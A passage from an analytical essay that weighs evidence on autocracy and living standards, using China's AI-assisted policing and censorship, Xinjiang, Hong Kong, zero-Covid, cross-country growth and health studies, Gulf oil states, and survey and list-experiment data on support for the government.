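where AI is the stock of systems the police had bought by the previous quarter, and every quantity is in standard deviations. The estimate of b was 0.92 and that of c was −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock, favourable weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92, and in one with a stock one standard deviation higher it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by half or more. Cameras alone made no difference, and nor did AI that hospitals, schools and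 other civilian bodies had bought.

The basic estimate of c is only marginally significant, though it is firmer when the researchers control for population. Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, so something else about these police forces could explain part of the result. China also censors news reports, so they are an imperfect record of protest, although the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not take their findings to mean that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, at least not yet.

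They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Companies that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49 percent more software two years later, including software for private customers. Repression therefore helped to pay for AI development, and AI let the police do more with fewer officers, which left fewer people who might one day refuse an order.

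The study covers cameras and face matching, but newer systems can also analyse text. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, a TechCrunch report from March 2025, described a database of 133,000 examples of content for a language model to flag, including complaints about rural poverty and police extorting businesses. A language model can recognise a veiled joke about the leadership that a list of banned words would miss. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes how police, courts and prisons use AI, and work on models that can monitor writing in Uyghur and Tibetan. Chatbots are censored too. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to several models, and those made in China refused to answer far more often than those made elsewhere.

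Workers have continued to protest despite this. Freedom House recorded nearly 2,500 strikes and other labour protests in China in 2025, up from about 1,600 in 2024. In August 2025 an unusually large crowd protested over a school bullying case in Sichuan province, and police broke it up by force.

### The one-child policy

The one-child policy affected families who had never thought of opposing the government. From about 1980 to 2015 it limited most urban couples to one child. Many rural couples could have two, and ethnic minorities could usually have one more than the Han Chinese majority.

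Local officials had birth quotas to meet. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people and performed more than 14 million abortions, according to official health statistics. These statistics do not show how many patients had a real choice. National law later banned coercion, but it continued. In 2012 officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy because her family had not paid a fine of 40,000 yuan. In 2014 a UN committee was still "seriously concerned" about reports of forced abortion and sterilisation, according to the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2022).

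The government has said the one-child policy prevented 400 million births and so helped to make China richer, but many demographers reject that number. Chinese women were having nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, before the policy began, and birth rates also fell steeply in countries such as Thailand without a similar policy. The policy probably did lower the birth rate further, but its benefit to living standards is doubtful, and China now has a shrinking workforce. Since 2022 the government has told family planning officials to discourage abortions that aren't medically necessary.

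### Xinjiang

The party has treated the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples of Xinjiang, in the far west, much more harshly than the Han majority. For its August 2022 assessment of the region, OHCHR used Chinese laws and statistics, satellite images, and leaked documents that it judged likely to be authentic. It also interviewed 40 people with direct knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in the region's facilities.

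From 2017 the authorities sent large numbers of people to what they called vocational education and training centres. The government said trainees could leave at any time, but none of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been able to, and none had seen a lawyer. Most spent between two and eighteen months there under armed guard, without knowing when they would get out. A leaked list of 311 detainees from one county gives reasons for their detention that include wearing a veil, having too many children, and applying for a passport without then going abroad.

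Nobody outside the government knows how many people it detained. Researchers using leaked local records estimated that 10 to 20 percent of minority adults in some counties were in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018. Freedom House puts the total for the region at more than one million. OHCHR concluded that the centres held "a substantial proportion" of the minority population but did not confirm a total.

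According to official court statistics, Xinjiang's courts gave sentences of five years or more to 8,136 people in 2016 and to 86,655 people in 2017, or 87 percent of everyone sentenced that year. Many of them must still be in prison, even though the government says it closed the training centres in 2019.

Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half in two years, from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. The national rate in 2019 was 10.5. In 2018 doctors in Xinjiang sterilised 243 people per 100,000, compared with 32 in China as a whole. Part of the change came from a 2017 rule that gave Uyghur and Han families the same limit on children. Officials enforced this limit much more strictly than the old one. Some women told the UN human rights office that officials had forced them to have abortions or be fitted with contraceptive devices.

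More than a million officials also stayed regularly in local people's homes as part of a programme. One woman, whose husband was in detention, described cooking for the officials while they taught her children that their father had "bad ideas".

The Chinese government says it was fighting terrorism, and blames separatists and extremists for thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016. It says there have been none since. Some attacks were real and killed many civilians. The government attributes the fall in births to urbanisation and modern attitudes, and points out that the Uyghur population grew from 10 million to 11.6 million between 2010 and 2020. But growth over the whole decade is weak evidence against a collapse in births that began in 2017. OHCHR's assessment found the detention arbitrary and discriminatory, and concluded that it may amount to crimes against humanity. China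 firmly opposed the assessment's publication, according to The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position*.

Xinjiang was getting richer in the same years. State media reported that 2.3 million people there escaped poverty between 2014 and 2018, 1.9 million of them in the south, where most Uyghurs live. Some of this progress may have involved coercion, since Freedom House reports that officials have pressured hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and others into factory jobs under programmes described as poverty relief. A farmer forced into factory work would count as a success in the income statistics. The detainees lost material welfare as well as freedom. They lost their earnings, and OHCHR found their accounts of torture and poor conditions credible.

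Freedom House rates Tibet separately and finds it even less free. The International Campaign for Tibet reports that Tibet scores 0 out of 100, below North Korea's 3.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong shows how quickly a ruler can take back civil liberties that people cannot defend by voting. Britain returned the city to China in 1997, after China promised that Hong Kong's way of life would not change for 50 years. In 2019 a proposed law on extradition to the mainland led to months of huge protests, some violent. That November, pro-democracy candidates won more than 80 percent of the seats on the district councils, the only bodies in which voters chose nearly all the members.

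On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the city's own legislature. Residents could not read the law until it took effect. It carries sentences of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces.

Less than two weeks later, about 600,000 people voted in an unofficial primary to choose pro-democracy candidates for the city's legislature. The organisers hoped to win a majority and vote down the budget, which under Hong Kong's constitution could force its leader to resign. Prosecutors called this a plot to commit subversion. In 2024 a court sentenced 45 of the organisers and candidates to between four and ten years in prison. By then Beijing had cut the number of directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90 and limited candidates to people it considers patriots. *Apple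 Daily*, the most outspoken newspaper, closed in 2021 after police arrested its editors and froze its money.

The Beijing and Hong Kong governments say the national security law ended the violence of 2019 and affects only a tiny minority. Police have arrested a few hundred people on national security grounds in a city of 7.5 million. But arresting a few editors and candidates was enough to close a newspaper and remove the political opposition for everyone else.

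Chinascope, a site that summarises Chinese-language news, reports that Freedom House's score for Hong Kong fell from 55 in 2020 to 40 in 2025, though Freedom House still rates the city "partly free". Life expectancy there is still about 85 years, among the highest in the world, so health statistics alone would not reveal the political change.

### Zero-Covid and the protests of November 2022

If material welfare were independent of political freedom, silencing people would not affect how long they lived. China's response to Covid-19 tested this several times in three years.

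At the end of December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with an illness like SARS. Police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. The government did not publicly confirm that the virus was passing between people until 20 January. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai et al., 2020) estimates from a model of the epidemic that acting one week earlier would have cut cases in China by 66 percent, and three weeks earlier by 95 percent. Censorship was only one cause of the delay, since doctors everywhere were slow to understand the virus. Li died of Covid in February 2020. Zhang Zhan, who had filmed conditions in Wuhan, went to prison for four years, and in September 2025 a court sentenced her to another four years.

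The same government then contained the virus better than almost any other. Under its zero-Covid policy, officials sealed off whole cities, tested everyone repeatedly and moved infected people to quarantine centres. China reported just over 5,000 Covid deaths in almost three years, while more than a million Americans died. Even if the true number was several times higher, the policy saved a great many lives. Two democracies, New Zealand and Taiwan, also kept deaths very low in 2020 and 2021.

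By 2022 the zero-Covid policy was failing because the Omicron variant spread too easily to contain, and vaccines offered an alternative. But Xi had made the policy a personal cause, and experts who questioned it in public risked censorship. Officials confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months, and some ran short of food. The economy grew by 3 percent that year, against a target of about 5.5 percent.

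On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue, which officials denied. Crowds protested in more than a dozen cities. Many people held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. Police stopped people to search their phones and traced others who had been near the protests. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions.

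The protests probably hastened a change that was already coming. Officials had relaxed some rules on 11 November, local governments were running out of money, and infections were rising anyway. Still, people without a vote had some influence over policy, because the leadership feared unrest.

The government had not prepared for the end of zero-Covid. Only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster, and regulators had not approved the foreign mRNA vaccines for general use. Officials reported only a few dozen Covid deaths until 14 January 2023, when they announced that about 60,000 people had died in hospital since early December. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao and colleagues, 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over (range 0.7 to 4.4 million). It relied on obituaries from three universities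 and on internet searches because the government had not released the necessary figures.

The central estimate of deaths is about 0.13 percent of China's population, less than half the share of Americans who died of Covid. China's government therefore did better than one leading democracy at keeping people alive, but much worse than it could have done with a few more weeks of warning in 2020 and a few months of vaccinating old people in 2022.

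## What comparisons across countries show about autocracy and living standards

China's record alone cannot show how autocracy affects living standards, because nobody can observe how China would have developed over the same years under an elected government. India, Taiwan and South Korea differ from China in too many other ways to show this. Researchers therefore compare many countries over many years, including countries that moved from autocracy to democracy or back.

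### Democracy and income

Democracies are richer on average. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) reports that between 1960 and 2010, GDP per head averaged about $8,100 in democracies and about $2,100 in other countries. But many democracies were rich for other reasons, so the gap could exist even if elections did nothing for growth.

Acemoglu and his co-authors looked instead at what happened when countries changed. Their panel, a dataset that follows the same places over time, covers 175 countries and includes 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. They found that countries tend to become democratic just after a slump. The recovery could then look like a benefit of democracy, or a careless comparison of income levels could blame democracy for the slump. To deal with this, they estimated

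income this year = b × democracy + (g₁ to g₄ × income in each of the last four years) + country + year + error

Income is the logarithm of GDP per head, and democracy is 1 if a country is democratic and 0 if it is not. The four earlier incomes account for the slump, the country term for lasting features such as geography, and the year term for worldwide booms and recessions. The estimate of b means democracy raised income by 0.787 percent in the first year. The four g's add up to 0.963, so most of a gain carries over into the next year, and the gains build up to 0.787 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent, in the long run. After 25 years the gain is about 17 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 7 to 27 percent.

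The method works only if countries that became democratic were not about to grow faster anyway, for reasons that don't show up in their recent incomes. As a check, the researchers used regional waves of democratisation, such as the one in Latin America in the 1980s. When its neighbours democratise, a country becomes more likely to do so too, whatever its own prospects. Using these waves, the researchers estimated an effect of about 25 percent. They also tried to allow for other changes that a wave can bring, such as freer trade.

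Other economists have found smaller effects of democracy, larger ones and none at all. Eberhardt, of the University of Nottingham, let the effect differ between countries and found an average gain of 10 percent. According to *Democracy Doesn't Always Happen Overnight*, many studies underestimate the gain because they treat democratization as a single event, when often controls loosen first and real democracy comes later. The Living Library's *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* summarises an Inter-American Development Bank working paper that used a survey of 165 experts to identify which transitions had economic causes. Growth did not improve after the transitions without such causes. This is a serious challenge to the view that democracy raises growth, although excluding so many transitions makes a moderate effect harder to detect.

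The result also depends on who counts as an autocrat. In *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper revised in January 2026, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) ran the same model with eight common definitions of autocracy and found that autocracies did significantly worse under five of them. Under some definitions, the difference shrank when they excluded hybrid regimes, which combine elections with authoritarian control. Campos (2026), in *The Political U*, uses a similar model to argue that hybrid regimes do economic harm of their own. Part of the apparent harm from autocracy may therefore come from hybrid regimes, which are poor evidence about a ruler with complete control.

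Blattman's data, like those of Acemoglu and his co-authors, end in 2010. There is some evidence that more democratic countries have grown more slowly since 2001, even when economists measure growth from satellite images.

Democracy probably raised incomes modestly in the late twentieth century. A 20 percent gain in income over 25 years amounts to only about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. By comparison, China's annual growth rate rose by about five percentage points after Mao, with no change in voting rights.

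### Democracy and adult health

Most research on democracy and health has measured deaths among infants and young children. *Democracy Matters for Child Health*, a 2025 paper, notes that most studies find better health under democracy, while a few find little or no effect. In the panel that Acemoglu and his co-authors used, child mortality was about a fifth lower 25 years after a country became democratic than it would otherwise have been.

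In *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) studied adults using data from 170 countries. They compared each of 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000, and remained so, with a "synthetic" twin. The twin was an average of 55 countries that stayed autocratic throughout, weighted to have similar income, schooling, urbanisation and child mortality to the new democracy. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15, excluding the effects of HIV, was 3 percent higher in the new democracies than in their twins. For a teenager with 55 years left to live, this is about 20 extra months.

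The benefit of democracy was largest for heart disease, tuberculosis and road accidents. Preventing these deaths takes years of ordinary work, such as checking blood pressure and enforcing speed limits. Foreign donors pay for little of this work and concentrate on HIV, malaria and children's health. With their help, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each added ten years or more to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016 under governments that their people had little chance of voting out.

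Bollyky's team also tested which part of democracy mattered by removing one component at a time from their measure. The link with these causes of death became statistically insignificant only when they removed free and fair elections, not when they removed free expression or freedom of association. This suggests that self-government, and not only civil liberties, helps people live longer. The evidence is weak, though, because the components usually occur together and the result for heart disease only just missed the usual threshold for significance.

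The size of the effect is open to doubt. The researchers chose countries where democracy lasted, and those may have been better run in other ways. The gain also began within a year, which is very fast if it came through clinics and tobacco taxes. Many poor countries don't record causes of death reliably, so their data come partly from statistical models.

### Why autocracies differ so much from each other

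Autocracies include some of the best economic performers and some of the worst. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) compared economic growth under regimes that lasted at least five years, counting a new regime whenever a country's rules for choosing and constraining leaders changed. More autocracies than democracies had very high growth, and more had very low growth.

Among the 313 regimes, 35 autocracies were in the fastest-growing fifth. Some might have grown quickly because of the country they ruled, a very low starting income or recovery from a disaster. Besley and Kudamatsu checked for each of these, and 21 of the 35 passed every check that applied to them. China after 1976 and Indonesia after 1967 were still in the top fifth after growth was adjusted for each country's long-run rate.

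Health varies widely too, even between autocracies with similar ideologies. Bollyky and his co-authors cite estimates that Cubans in 1970 lived 4.7 years longer than expected for their country's level of development. From 1980 to 2000, life expectancy in China was lower than expected.

Besley and Kudamatsu explain the difference by who can remove the ruler. In their model, every autocrat depends on a "selectorate" of insiders, such as generals or senior party members. If these insiders can replace a bad leader and stay in power themselves, the leader has a reason to govern well. If they expect to lose power with him, they will tolerate almost anything, which may be how Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for 32 years while the country grew poorer. In line with this, successful autocracies replaced their leaders more often than unsuccessful ones.

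Blattman and his co-authors found a similar pattern. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies and 2.3 percent in autocracies where a party or other institution limited the ruler. In personalist autocracies, where one person or a small clique held power, it averaged 1.4 percent. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years. The gap held up in their full statistical model for only three of seven combinations of measures, and the measures of personalism differ so much that some don't count Mao's rule as personalist. But in the results where autocracies did significantly worse than democracies, the personalist ones accounted for the difference.

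The autocracies that raised living standards were mostly ones in which some group could remove the leader. An autocrat whose aligned AI controlled the army and the police would not need to keep any such group on his side, so people under him would have less reason to expect similar gains.

### Why the average misleads when there is only one ruler

Suppose that every democracy grows at 2 percent a year. Half of all autocracies grow at 6 percent, and the other half shrink by 2 percent. Average growth is 2 percent under both systems. If everyone starts with an income of $10,000, these are their incomes after 25 years.

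| | Income after 25 years |
|--|--|
| Democracy | $16,400 |
| Good autocrat | $42,900 |
| Bad autocrat | $6,000 |
| Average of the two autocrats | $24,500 |

Autocracy now looks much better on average, but the half of its people who live under the bad autocrat are poorer than when they started, and the high average does not help them. Extra money also matters more to the poor. If every doubling of income does a person the same amount of good, gambling on an autocrat is slightly worse than the democracy's steady 2 percent growth.

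People are much more likely to get a good ruler if they can replace a bad one. Suppose each new ruler has an even chance of being good or bad, and people keep a good ruler but replace a bad one after five years. The chance of having only bad rulers for 25 years is then one in 32, compared with one in two if they can never replace the first ruler.

The world has so far had many autocrats at once, and most ruled for no more than a few decades. Zaireans could flee to other countries, and the Chinese could change course after Mao died. If one ruler controlled the whole world through AI, nobody would have anywhere else to go, and everyone's living standards could depend on how that ruler happened to govern for a very long time.

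### What satellites reveal about official growth

Some autocracies may rank near the top of growth tables because they exaggerate their growth. Martinez (2022) compared official growth figures with night-time light recorded by satellites in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* Richer places use more light at night, and a government cannot easily fake the amount that satellites record.

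Martínez examined how much reported GDP rises when a country's lights grow by a given amount, without assuming that light measures income exactly. Reported GDP rises more in autocracies, even after he accounts for many other differences between countries, and he estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 percent. An autocracy that grew at 3 percent a year would report about 4 percent, and after twenty years its official income would be 22 percent too high.

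Differences in how autocracies use electricity could explain part of this gap, but some details point to manipulation. The gap is wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate or fewer checks to stop them. Martínez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies inflate figures for public investment and government consumption, but not figures such as trade, which other countries can verify. Statisticians may have good reason to fear reporting accurate figures. The Becker Friedman Institute notes that the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because their findings were unwelcome.

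Elected governments manipulate their figures too. Chan and his co-authors, also using night-time lights, found that democracies overstated growth before support for the government rose. Still, if autocracies overstate growth more, studies based on official GDP make autocracy look better than it is. These studies may also understate what a country gains by becoming democratic, because its official figures become less inflated at the same time.

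### Famine and democracy

Amartya Sen, who at nine saw people starving in the Bengal famine of 1943, argues that functioning democracies never have famines. His argument rests partly on the fact that famines are usually cheap to prevent. A famine rarely affects more than a small part of the population, and the government can give those people food or paid work. An elected government that fails to do so risks losing office, and a free press makes it hard for the government to claim ignorance. During China's famine in 1959, Mao faced neither competitive elections nor a free press.

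Sen's claim depends on how "famine" and "functioning" are defined. Droughts caused severe hunger in democratic India, in Bihar in 1966 and Maharashtra in 1972, and researchers dispute how many people died. Hunger also killed people in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both had elected governments. Sen's defenders reply that the death tolls were far below those of the great famines, or that these democracies functioned poorly. The second reply risks making the claim true by definition if the famine itself is the evidence that a democracy functioned poorly.

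Democracy also does little for people who cannot vote in it. Britain was a democracy during the Bengal famine of 1943, but the people of Bengal had no say in electing its Parliament. Most autocracies avoid famine most of the time, especially when they are at peace and no longer very poor.

Even so, nothing like China's famine has happened under a government that the victims could vote out. An autocrat's AI could do part of what a free press does, since it could count the grain in every village and would not lie to please him. He would then know that people were starving, but he would not lose power if he ignored them.

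### Oil-rich autocracies

Oil states are the closest existing example of countries whose rulers don't need their people's labour. A small workforce, much of it foreign, can pump enough oil or gas to pay for an entire government. The rulers of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Equatorial Guinea have all had such income, but living standards differ widely among the three countries. The figures here are approximate and based on World Bank and United Nations data for 2023. Cameroon, which borders Equatorial Guinea and has much less oil per person, is included for comparison.

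| | GDP per head | Life expectancy | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births |
|--|--|--|--|
| Qatar | $75,000 | 82 | 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | $50,000 | 83 | 5 |
| Equatorial Guinea | $7,000 | 64 | 70 |
| Cameroon | $1,800 | 64 | 70 |

Equatorial Guinea has about four times Cameroon's income per head, but its life expectancy is no higher. The gap between income and health was wider at the height of its oil boom. Around 2008, its measured income per head was higher than Poland's, yet roughly one child in ten died before the age of five.

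Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, when he overthrew his uncle. His government spent heavily on roads, grand buildings and a new capital in the rainforest, but little on clinics and schools. In 2017 a French court convicted his son, the country's vice-president, of embezzlement, after investigators seized his sports cars and a Paris mansion.

Qatari citizens get free healthcare and education, pay no income tax and can usually count on a government job. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the government raised citizens' civil service pay by 60 percent, although Qatar had seen no serious protests.

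The two rulers' choices explain only part of the difference. Qatar has had far more oil and gas money per person, and Obiang inherited a country that his uncle's terror had wrecked. But Cameroon's government kept people alive just as long with much less money, so poverty alone cannot excuse Equatorial Guinea's results.

Oil may even help bad rulers survive. Besley and Kudamatsu discuss a theory in which a dictator uses oil money to bribe whichever group might otherwise overthrow him, so he doesn't have to govern well to keep power.

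### Foreign workers in the Gulf

Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the rest are migrant workers, many from South Asia, who build towers, drive taxis and clean houses. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay depended on an employer, and many employers kept workers' passports or withheld their wages.

Qatar has since reformed the system. In 2020 it let workers change jobs without their employer's permission, and in 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month. Rights groups say employers still find ways to stop workers from leaving. The Guardian reported in 2021 that more than 6,500 workers from five South Asian countries had died in Qatar over the previous ten years. That number covers every cause of death, and the government said it was in line with the size of the workforce.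 But officials often attributed the deaths of young men to natural causes without a post-mortem, so nobody knows how many died from heat or overwork.

The health figures in the table don't fully reflect this. Employers recruit mostly young, healthy people, and workers who fall seriously ill often go home, where their deaths are not included in Gulf statistics.

Citizens of the Gulf states live better than migrants, even though the rulers depend more on migrants' work, so the need for labor doesn't explain whom the rulers look after. Citizens are few enough to be cheap to support, many have family or tribal ties to the rulers, and they could cause trouble if they were unhappy. The state can deport a migrant who complains. An autocrat with AI might treat his whole population as Qatar treats its citizens, but the Gulf shows that the same ruler can be generous to one group and harsh to another.

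### How AI wealth would differ from oil wealth

AI could make it easier for an autocrat to be generous. Wealth from superintelligence might keep growing, whereas oil runs out and its price falls. Equatorial Guinea's income per head dropped by more than half after its oil boom. Oil money also has to pass through ministries that may be corrupt or incompetent before it pays for vaccinations, while AI systems could do the work of both the ministry and the clinic.

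But oil has not freed any ruler from needing other people. Gulf monarchs rely on foreign engineers to produce the oil, foreign customers to buy it, soldiers to guard them and the United States for protection. They also have to guard against their relatives. In 1995 Qatar's crown prince deposed his father with the support of much of the ruling family. A ruler protected by AI would have much less reason to fear such a coup.

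## What surveys and experiments show about how people value freedom

Figures on income and lifespan don't show what people think of their own lives. A retired teacher in Chengdu may or may not feel that a longer, richer life makes up for having no vote. Researchers have tried to find out by asking people how satisfied they are, what they think of their government, and what they would give up for democracy. The main difficulty is that people who live under an autocrat may have good reasons not to answer honestly.

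### Life satisfaction in China since 1990

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries to rate their satisfaction with life as a whole from 1 to 10. In 1990 the average Chinese answer was 7.29, near the middle of the countries surveyed, although China was one of the poorest. Its output per head at least quadrupled over the next twenty years. People in richer countries usually report higher satisfaction, and Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010*, calculated from that pattern that China's average should have risen by 0.6 to 1 point.

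Instead it fell by 0.76 points between 1990 and 2001 and then only partly recovered. *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015*, by Easterlin, Wang and Wang, reports a 2012 average of 6.85, significantly below the 1990 level. Three other series that go back to the 1990s show the same dip between 2000 and 2005.

They attribute it mainly to unemployment and the loss of social security. In 1990 most urban workers had what Chinese people called an "iron rice bowl", a job for life with subsidised food, housing, healthcare and a pension. The government then shut, shrank or sold thousands of inefficient state firms. In little more than a decade, 50 million of their 78 million workers lost their jobs, and many who kept theirs feared they would be next. In 2002, 48 percent of people in one survey called the economic situation bad, even though the economy was growing fast. By 2014 only 6 percent did.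 Satisfaction fell among the poorest third of the population and rose among the richest third, so growth did seem to make those who gained most from it more satisfied.

Political freedom can't explain these swings, because China had almost none throughout the period. Since it didn't vary, nobody can measure its effect, so the data don't show that freedom is unimportant to Chinese people. Easterlin and colleagues also found that people's sense of freedom to choose the course of their lives barely changed, although by then most Chinese people could choose their own jobs. Perhaps people judge their freedom by what they have come to expect.

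The 1990 figure is the weakest part of this evidence. The interviews took place a year after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, when people had good reason to sound content. Easterlin and colleagues defend the figure by noting that every income and education group averaged above 7, and that the Soviet Union's average before its own transition was almost identical, at 7.26. But fear could have raised the answers of all those groups, and of Soviet citizens too. The comparison with later years may also be biased in the other direction, because surveys tend to miss rural migrants in the cities, who are usually less satisfied than other city people and were far more numerous by 2010.

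It also isn't clear who is unhappiest. Graham, Zhou and Zhang, in *Happiness and health in China*, found the most unhappiness and reported mental health problems among city residents, the better educated and private-sector workers, the groups that had gained or stood to gain most from the reforms. This can be true even if the poor have lost the most satisfaction since 1990, because they started out about as satisfied as the rich and the gap between the two narrowed again after 2000.

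More recent figures are better. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, uses surveys in which people rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. China's average for 2023 to 2025 was 6.07, and China is among the countries that have gained most since 2006–2010. China's growth seems to have made people much more satisfied since 2006, which was near the bottom of the dip, but it may have made little difference since 1990.

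| | Rank out of 147 | Average, 0 to 10 |
|--|--|--|
| United Arab Emirates | 21 | 6.82 |
| United States | 23 | 6.82 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 6.71 |
| China | 65 | 6.07 |
| South Korea | 67 | 6.04 |
| Hong Kong | 90 | 5.57 |
| India | 116 | 4.54 |

People in the Emirates rate their lives as highly as Americans do, and Chinese people rate theirs about as highly as South Koreans, who are much richer and choose their own government. John Knight, an Oxford economist, notes the standard worry that people in different places may use the rating scale differently. Even so, these ratings make it hard to conclude that people without a vote must feel their lives are going badly.

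Personal autonomy has a clearer link with satisfaction. Respondents to the same survey say whether they are satisfied with their freedom to decide what to do with their lives. Helliwell and colleagues estimated how national averages on the ladder vary with this answer and five other factors, including income and health. If the share of people satisfied with their freedom is ten percentage points higher, the ladder average is about 0.15 points higher, other things being equal. Doubling income goes with a rise of 0.297 × ln 2, or about 0.21 points, which is roughly the same as the rise when 13 more people in every hundred are satisfied with their freedom. Freedom also goes with more laughter and enjoyment the day before, whereas income does not once the other factors are held constant.

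These are correlations, and they may arise because cheerful people say they are satisfied with everything. To test this, Helliwell and his co-authors split each country's respondents at random and used one half's answers about freedom to predict the other half's life ratings. The results hardly changed, so individual moods don't explain the correlations, though national habits of answering still could. The question is also about running one's own life, so someone in Dubai can answer yes without ever having voted.

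### Approval of the government

Between 2003 and 2016, a Chinese polling firm interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face for Harvard's Ash Center, in eight rounds across towns and countryside. Cunningham, Saich and Turiel (2020) report in *Understanding CCP Resilience* that satisfaction with every level of government rose.

| Satisfied with the | 2003 | 2016 |
|--|--|--|
| Central government | 86% | 93% |
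| Provincial government | 75% | 82% |
| County government | 52% | 74% |
| Township government | 44% | 70% |

Satisfaction with local government rose most among poorer people and those in inland regions, where the state was extending health insurance and pensions. Most of this extra rise disappeared when the researchers accounted for inequality, roads and local spending on services, which suggests that people were responding to what they received. The share of people who thought local officials were generally clean fell to 35 percent in 2011, after several scandals, and rose to 65 percent in 2016, after Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption.

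A separate survey in June 2016 compared people's opinions of their local air with pollution readings from the same city on the same day. People judged the air fairly accurately, but their satisfaction with life depended less on how dirty it was than on whether it was better or worse than usual for their city. They had apparently got used to the usual smog, even though it was shortening their lives.

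Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that the party has earned much of its support and could lose it if living standards stopped improving. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* cautions that the satisfaction figures may not reflect performance. One reason for doubt, shown in the table, is that Chinese people report being much happier with the central government than with their township government, while Americans tend to prefer their local politicians. Chinese people may sincerely believe that local officials mishandle good central policies, but it is also much safer for them to criticize a township official than Xi Jinping.

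People can honestly approve of their government and still want a vote. For example, a farmer can be pleased with the new clinic and still want a say in who runs the county.

### How a list experiment works

Preference falsification means that people state a view they do not hold because their real view is dangerous to state. A list experiment lets respondents answer honestly without exposing themselves.

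Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group read three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and say only how many they agree with. People in the second group do the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If someone in the second group answers "two", nobody can tell whether the statement about Xi was one of them.

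Suppose the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.7 must come from the fourth statement, which means about 70 percent of people support Xi, although the researchers don't know which people.

This protection fails for anyone in the second group who agrees with none of the statements, since an answer of zero reveals that they don't support Xi. Researchers therefore try to choose the harmless statements so that hardly anyone agrees with all of them or none of them.

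Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran two online surveys of this kind in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people in each. They matched their samples to China's 2010 census by age, gender, income and province, and asked the same questions both directly and through lists.

| | Asked directly | List experiment |
|--|--|--|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | about 94% | 65 to 70% |
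| The government works for the people | 90 to 94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 85 to 89% | just over 50% |

When asked directly, 64 percent of respondents said they would not join a protest against the government, and only 8 percent of those gave fear as their reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting.

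Ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese people to say they supported Xi when asked directly, but about 20 percentage points less likely to indicate support in the list experiment. That reversal is difficult to explain except by fear, and minorities have more to be afraid of after what the government has done in Xinjiang.

### How much support is hidden

Other researchers have found smaller gaps. Hickel compares several list experiments in *Support for government in China*. Wenfang Tang added one to the World Values Survey in 2012–13 and found support for the national government only 4 percentage points lower than with direct questions. Later experiments estimated trust in the national government or its leaders at between 62 and 77 percent. Carter and his co-authors object that Tang's interviews were done in person, that some respondents counted statements on their fingers, and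 that too many agreed with all of the statements or none.

*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often people skip questions about the regime, or answer "don't know", with how often they do so for political questions that aren't sensitive. In many authoritarian countries the difference is no larger than in democracies, though it tends to be larger in countries without competitive elections for the top office, such as China. The paper also cites experiments in which Chinese people's answers were no more politically correct when they were told that a survey was connected to the party. This is evidence against widespread fear, but it isn't very strong, because a frightened person can always safely answer "I support the government" instead of skipping the question.

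List experiments may also exaggerate hidden opposition. Counting statements takes more effort than answering one question, and people who rush may undercount, especially when the list is longer. Carter and his co-authors excluded the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and got much the same results when they also excluded inattentive ones. They suspect that their experiment instead understates opposition, because people who believe the state can watch everything they do online may not trust a list either.

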